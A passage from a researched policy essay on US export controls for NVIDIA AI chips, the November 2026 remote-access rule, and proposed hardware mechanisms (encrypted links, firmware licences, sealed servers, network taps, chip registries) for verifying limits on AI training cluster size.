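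The A800 and H800 were the obvious loophole. They gave Chinese buyers the full computing speed of the restricted chips with slower links, and software could make up for much of the difference. Without the data-rate condition, both chips fell under the rule because of their computing speed alone. The density limit addressed a related loophole, in which a buyer could connect a larger number of smaller chips, each below the speed limit, into an equally powerful cluster.

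NVIDIA then designed another chip for China, the H20. This time it cut the computing speed and restored NVLink to 900 GB/s.

| Chip | Computing speed under the rules | NVLink | Licence needed under the 2022 criteria | Licence needed under the 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | yes | yes |
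| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 GB/s | no | no |

The speeds in the table are rounded. The H20's exact figure, 2,368, was just below 2,400, where the 2023 rule's next restriction began. Each time, NVIDIA reduced the restricted quality only as much as it had to. A cap on switch traffic could lead to similar changes, such as larger pods with faster internal links, unless the rule also fixed pod size.

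Export policy did not entirely drop the data rate between chips. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA in a letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter did not restore the general criterion of 2022.

Policy has since moved further away from limiting the links between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip qualifies if its computing speed is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 meets both limits, and its NVLink runs at the full 900 GB/s. A Chinese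 buyer with a licence could therefore get faster links than the H800 had.

### Which rules apply to switches and network cards now?

The computer section of the US export list has no entry specifically for AI switches or AI network cards. Its main AI entry, 4A090, covers only equipment that contains a restricted AI chip, which an ordinary switch doesn't. Connecting equipment covered by 4A003.g faces stricter requirements if it also meets the conditions of 4A090, but a switch would meet them only if it contained such a chip.

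Other rules can still prevent a sale, depending on the buyer or the intended use. Companies on the US Entity List, including Huawei, need a licence for almost any American product. Separate controls on supercomputers in China can apply to some network equipment if the exporter knows it will go into such a machine. Neither rule requires a switch to measure traffic or enforce a limit, and neither restricts how many chips an American company may connect.

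### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest American rule deals with access to AI chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country that it could not have imported.

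Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities also suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

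The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

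The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion high. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed that the chip rules also use. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the threshold. The rule counts computing power used to either train or serve a model, whereas the proposed traffic caps would leave serving unrestricted.

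Network speed does not count toward that total. The chips in a data center with 1,000 H100s would still exceed the threshold if the owner installed slower switches, replaced governed switches with unmanaged ones, or removed the switches altogether.

The network matters only in deciding which data centers to count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning data centers networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s at each of two sites would be below the threshold at each site but above it if the sites counted as linked.

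That gives operators a reason to reorganize. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the government could add them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The law firm's description of a link includes no minimum data rate, so sites that trained one model together through DiLoCo might count as linked even if they exchanged data slowly and rarely. But an operator could argue that such sites do not balance workloads or work as a unified whole, and the rule is too new for anyone to have tested that argument.

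## Can chips be made to work only on a governed network?

An owner can replace a governed switch or network card because ordinary AI chips exchange data over any compatible network. Binding a chip to approved equipment would make it useless, or very slow, on anything else. Researchers have also proposed measures for chips without this feature, such as sealing racks and monitoring cables. These measures suit existing clusters, but they work only while inspectors have access to the building.

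### Keys for approved groups

If an outside body controlled the keys to encrypted links between chips, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, replacing the switches would not help the owner. An unmanaged switch would still deliver the data, but the receiving chips could not decrypt it.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, describe how such a group could form. Their design is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It puts a small, publicly auditable processor next to the AI chip to check that the chip's work follows agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. The processors set up a group as follows:

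1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each processor asks the outside body for permission. The body replies with a signed approval, which can include limits on time or bandwidth, and with the public keys of the permitted partners.
3. Each processor creates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key with the partners' public keys and sends it to them.
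4. The partners decrypt the session key, check the approval and use the key to read the data that follow.

The body that issues the approvals therefore has a full list of the group's members, which a switch cannot provide. In another version, the processors look up their partners' keys in a local table. The processors then don't depend on a central service, but the outside body no longer approves each new group.

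Encryption would slow the chips only slightly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing capacity. On the 26-million-chip-hour run from the earlier sections, that would be about 0.8 million chip-hours. They estimate that encrypting the 400 Gb/s that leaves through the network card would take about 0.2%, and modern network cards already have circuits for encryption.

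Each sender uses the same session key for all its partners, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one device could read messages from every sender that had shared a key with it, or imitate those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a separate private key, which would make imitation easier to detect.

Even if the outside body controlled the keys, it would still have to cap the bandwidth into and out of each group. Owners have to be able to take data out, including copies of the model. A developer could average copies from several groups, much as DiLoCo does, without any chip contacting one outside its own group.

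### What current chips can encrypt

NVIDIA has been adding encryption to its chips for commercial reasons. This feature, called confidential computing, lets customers rent chips without having to trust the cloud company that runs them. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic but not its NVLink traffic. In confidential mode, data also pass through an extra buffer, which slows transfers. Petrie and Aarne point out that in 2025 this mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly.

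The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt PCIe traffic without the extra buffer, but only if the processor at the other end supports this too. NVIDIA says that its Grace processor doesn't support confidential computing but that Vera, its 2026 successor, does. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 processors, including all of NVLink. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds that NVIDIA's software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s.

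These racks can also prove which parts they contain through attestation, in which each device signs a report about itself with a built-in key. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) program includes an NVIDIA talk on attesting dozens of AI chips, processors and NVLink switches as one system, and on a version that covers several machines.

This provides most of the mechanisms that O'Gara and colleagues wanted, but it does not limit how many racks can join a job. To impose that limit, NVIDIA would have to make encryption compulsory and have its chips accept only approved partners. Signed firmware might be enough to do this on Vera Rubin. H100s would need new silicon to encrypt NVLink, but that matters less for a limit between pods because data leave an H100 server through PCIe and the network card.

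As of April 2026, Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between their AI chips, according to nacicankaya. A rule based on encrypted links would therefore cover new NVIDIA racks first, and an owner could avoid it by buying another brand.

Chips that need new silicon would take years to become common. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, this displacement would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

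### Licences in signed firmware

Firmware could tie some existing chips to a governed network sooner. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, so an owner can't simply write a version without the limit. A new version could require a licence from the manufacturer or a regulator every few weeks, and the issuer could refuse to renew it if the governed network was no longer in place.

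Ansari describes a RAND proposal of this kind, in which a chip drops to 1% of its computing speed when its licence runs out. Scher and Thiergart want the same hundredfold slowdown from a bandwidth cap, but changing the network or the training method would not get around the licence limit. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the commercial side of the idea is familiar.

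The manufacturer has to cooperate, because nobody else can sign the firmware. The owner also has to install it. An owner who expected a limit could refuse the update, unless inspectors checked the version or the owner needed the update for another reason. Signed firmware is also weaker than a purpose-built circuit. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept firmware without a valid signature.

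### A governed card in a sealed server

For chips that can't enforce a limit, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to put the FlexHEG processor. All traffic to other racks passes through the card, which can encrypt that traffic and read the AI chip's memory. A third party could build such a card without the chipmaker's help.

Amazon uses its own network cards with NVIDIA chips, which shows that a regulator's card could be added to existing designs. But an owner could remove the card just as easily, so it needs an enclosure that keeps it with the chips and leaves no other fast connection available.

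A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage when someone opens it, which is useful only if an inspector checks it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and permanently disables the chip. Only the second type can enforce a promise about how the chip will be used, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can ignore a broken seal.

Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, but mostly for small devices that store encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is unknown, and a state would have to open thousands of them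 to free a large cluster.

### Searching for undeclared links

Sealing every server may be unnecessary if inspectors can find any connection that bypasses the governed equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways hidden equipment could carry data past the monitored cables, and estimates that inspectors could limit such traffic to a few kilobits per second. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works.

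At 5 kb/s, one compressed update in the Llama 3.1 405B example would take almost seven months to send. Searches of that quality would make hidden links useless for training and would be far stricter than any of the proposed caps.

The MIRI design puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks and adds sensors, jammers and power-line filters. The parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Training clusters would cost more to secure because each fast link would need its own converter at the boundary to make sure that the declared optical cables carry nothing extra. The converters would add a few percent to the price of the servers.

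These figures leave out guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart for a thorough search could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment each time. The estimates also come from a three-week review of the literature, and MIRI has not built the system.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI (nacicankaya on Substack), proposes using cameras and sensors to constantly monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, what signals the servers emit and whether anyone has moved the monitoring cables. Inspectors would also check seals, sensors and optical parts at random.

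Linking separate pods through compromised devices would require at least one such device in every pod in the run, which is the best reply to the objection that a few would be enough. If half the pods took part, inspectors who thoroughly searched five randomly chosen pods would have a 97% chance of finding a violation. If they instead searched individual servers at random, and each participating pod had one compromised server among its 16, they would need to search about 95 servers for a 95% chance.

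That calculation assumes that a search always finds any compromised device. Inspectors might miss a well-hidden modification, which is why MIRI proposes taking some machines apart. Another safeguard is to limit the bandwidth at the edge of each pod, so that a compromised device inside still has to send its data out through the cap.

### Copying traffic from the cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a monitoring device. On an optical cable, the tap can be a splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light and adds no delay. The monitoring device computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if any of the data change, and sends the inspectors only the hash, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to enter the matching data into an isolated computer, which checks whether the data fit the work the owner declared.

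Unlike a governed switch, a tap on a cable keeps working when the owner replaces the equipment at either end. However, a tap can only make a violation likely to be detected and cannot slow the traffic, so someone has to be able to punish the owner afterwards.

Taps are cheapest where a data center connects to the outside world. nacicankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. A data center with 200,000 chips serving users would send about 600 Gb/s through that connection. Even with a hundred times as much traffic, the equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for the first phase of Colossus, xAI's data center.

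Taps at the outer edge do not record traffic between pods in the same building, which is the traffic a limit on cluster size has to cover. Taps inside the data center would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of its price, depending on which network layer they covered. The cheapest design puts a splitter on every optical link between units of 256 chips. An optical switch then connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the monitoring device.

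The device would record about 0.01% of the traffic. In the Llama example, that averages about 81 MB from each pod's ordinary gradient exchange, or about 1 MB with Covenant's compression. Random selection would often miss a single short exchange, but a training run repeats the exchange thousands of times.

Tapping the storage network as well would reveal which models the chips load. nacicankaya puts the cost at 0.3% to 0.5% in one part of the note and 0.6% to 0.75% in another, and the component prices listed there support the lower range.

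Copper cables, common over distances of up to about 3 to 5 meters, are much harder to tap. A splitter does not work on them, so an electronic device has to read the signal and send it on. Either the switch maker or the makers of signal boosters have to add a monitoring output to their chips. nacicankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

This gap may not matter for NVIDIA racks, because most limits would let the chips in a rack communicate freely anyway. Google's clusters are a bigger problem, because a whole training run can take place without using the scale-out network. Many of the optical links inside these clusters also send light both ways through one fiber, which leaves little light to spare for a splitter.

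Encryption can also interfere with taps. If the owner has the session keys, inspectors can ask for them after the job finishes. If the keys never leave the chips, as in NVIDIA's confidential computing, nobody can decrypt the recorded data later. A tap could still measure traffic volume, which is enough to enforce a bandwidth cap but not to check what the chips were computing. A regulator who wanted both encrypted groups and readable taps would need to design the two together.

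Most importantly, every path between pods must pass through a tap. An owner who installed new switches but kept the old cables would remain under observation, but one who also laid new cables would escape it unless inspectors noticed the cables. Taps therefore depend on the same searches as a bandwidth cap.

### Fingerprints at the outer edge

A treaty between rival states needs monitoring devices that both sides can accept. The inspected state would worry that a foreign device was leaking its secrets, and the inspecting state would worry that the owner had tampered with the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the cluster's outer edge that does not require both sides to trust any one chip.

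The device computes hashes of all the data that enter and leave. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the owner can repeat the calculation and confirm that the device sent nothing but hashes. The device puts random numbers in the parts of each message that could hide information, such as certain numbers in the header. The owner and the inspectors both contribute to those random numbers, so neither can choose them. The device sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no hidden signal.

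This system would record what left the data center but would not limit the size of a cluster inside it. An owner could still connect every chip in the building for one training run and would risk discovery only when the results left the building. The researchers therefore suggest additional taps on the internal network.

They also identify a leak that the device doesn't stop. A model's answers can vary slightly between runs, and an owner could hide data in that variation. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have already done so.

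The device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The researchers expect a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. As with all taps, they assume that guards and inspectors have ruled out any other path out of the building.

### Tracking chips, switches and optics

Inspectors also need to know that they have found all the equipment. A registry could give every advanced AI chip an identity and track it from the factory to the data center to its destruction. Ansari rates such a registry as "near-term". It is practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could produce chips below 14 nanometers.

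A chip can also help prove where it is. It answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. An exporting government could use it to check that chips had not moved to another country, but the method does not show which switches the chips use.

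Registries would work less well for network equipment than for AI chips. The few designers of the fastest switch chips could keep a list of buyers, but an owner of AI chips could still build a second network from slower switches and widely sold optical modules. Inspectors can use registries to locate AI chips, but registries are unlikely to prevent someone from buying a second network.

Governments could also register clusters. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of network bandwidth. President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025. The order relied on companies' own reports, so it would not have revealed a replacement network that the owner left out.

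### Which remedies hold against which owner?

| Remedy | Estimated cost | Chips already installed? | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links with controlled keys | about 3% of an H100's computing capacity for NVLink | mostly no | stolen keys, or models averaged outside the group |
| Licences in signed firmware | not estimated | yes, if the owner installs it | an attack on the signature check |
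| Governed network card in a sealed server | not estimated | yes | a state opens the enclosures |
| Enclosures, sensors and searches | 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price, plus staff | yes | inspectors miss a hidden link |
| Taps inside the data center | 0.2–1.5% of its price | yes, on optical links | copper links or new cables |
| Taps at the outer edge | under 0.01% of its price | yes | no record of traffic inside |
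| Chip registry | not estimated | partly | the owner hides a second network |

Fairly weak measures could be enough against a company under domestic law. Petrie and Aarne think that even software checks, backed by the security features of current chips, might be enough, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat them. Its engineers, suppliers and installers would all have to keep quiet. Adding taps and occasional searches would make a secret replacement network very risky.

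Seals and taps do little to control export customers, because the exporting government usually has nobody on site to check them. That leaves methods that bind chips to the network remotely, through encrypted groups, licences and location checks. These methods suit future sales much better than chips customers already own, because the seller can require new firmware before delivery but has little power afterwards. A seller could also make inspections a condition of sale, though customers might then prefer another supplier.

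A state that wants to cheat secretly on a treaty may have experts who can defeat any single device, but one discovery could end the agreement. That favours several overlapping checks over one very strong lock. Cankaya argues that rival states should not rely on chips they both trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Instead, each side would use its own chips to check the other's results, and both would rely on parts simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters.

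Taps and inspections could not stop a state that openly abandoned the treaty, because it could expel the inspectors and reconnect its racks with any fast equipment it had. The other parties would know immediately, and they would have some time to respond if inspectors had already removed the spare switches and cables. Only chips that disabled themselves would continue to enforce the limit, and a state might eventually defeat those too.

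### Burdens on legitimate users

Frequent failures would make sealed hardware inconvenient to maintain. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3 training run to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about once a month, and a sealed server of eight chips about once every nine months. An owner could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. Spares work better in an NVIDIA rack, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grid, where a failed chip interrupts its neighbors' network paths.

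Taps could also cause failures, because a splitter takes light from the production link and some links in a large network have little to spare. According to nacicankaya, even a 10% splitter would measurably raise the failure rate.

How much private data is exposed depends on the design. A bandwidth cap does not require anyone to read the data, and hashes reveal almost nothing by themselves. But owners would have to keep the original data, including customers' requests, for as long as inspectors might ask about it. A FlexHEG card that reads a chip's memory could expose far more. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be public so that outsiders can check it for hidden functions, but it is difficult to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

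False alarms would harm both sides. A hash mismatch could mean cheating, faulty equipment or an accidental bit flip. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but excusing every error would let a cheater pass off violations as accidents. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

Binding could also tie customers to one supplier. If NVIDIA chips accepted only approved network equipment, NVIDIA might have a large say in what was approved. Companies now mix switches and cards from several manufacturers, which helps them negotiate prices and get around shortages. Large cloud companies have also designed their own cards and security systems, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these to be costly. An independent body could approve any product that met a published standard, but each new product would still have to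 wait for approval.

Encrypted links would also benefit buyers by making it harder to steal a model while it trains. That may be why chipmakers are adding encryption even though no rule requires it. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% normally and about 5% if regulations required it. Most of the estimates above are within that range.

Outside control may be harder to accept than the cost. Whoever issues the keys or licences could stop a company's work by mistake, under political pressure or after being hacked. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because it would give whoever controlled it a powerful means of coercion. Some proposals would require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that power. A country that expected its chips to be disabled would have good reason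 to buy them elsewhere.
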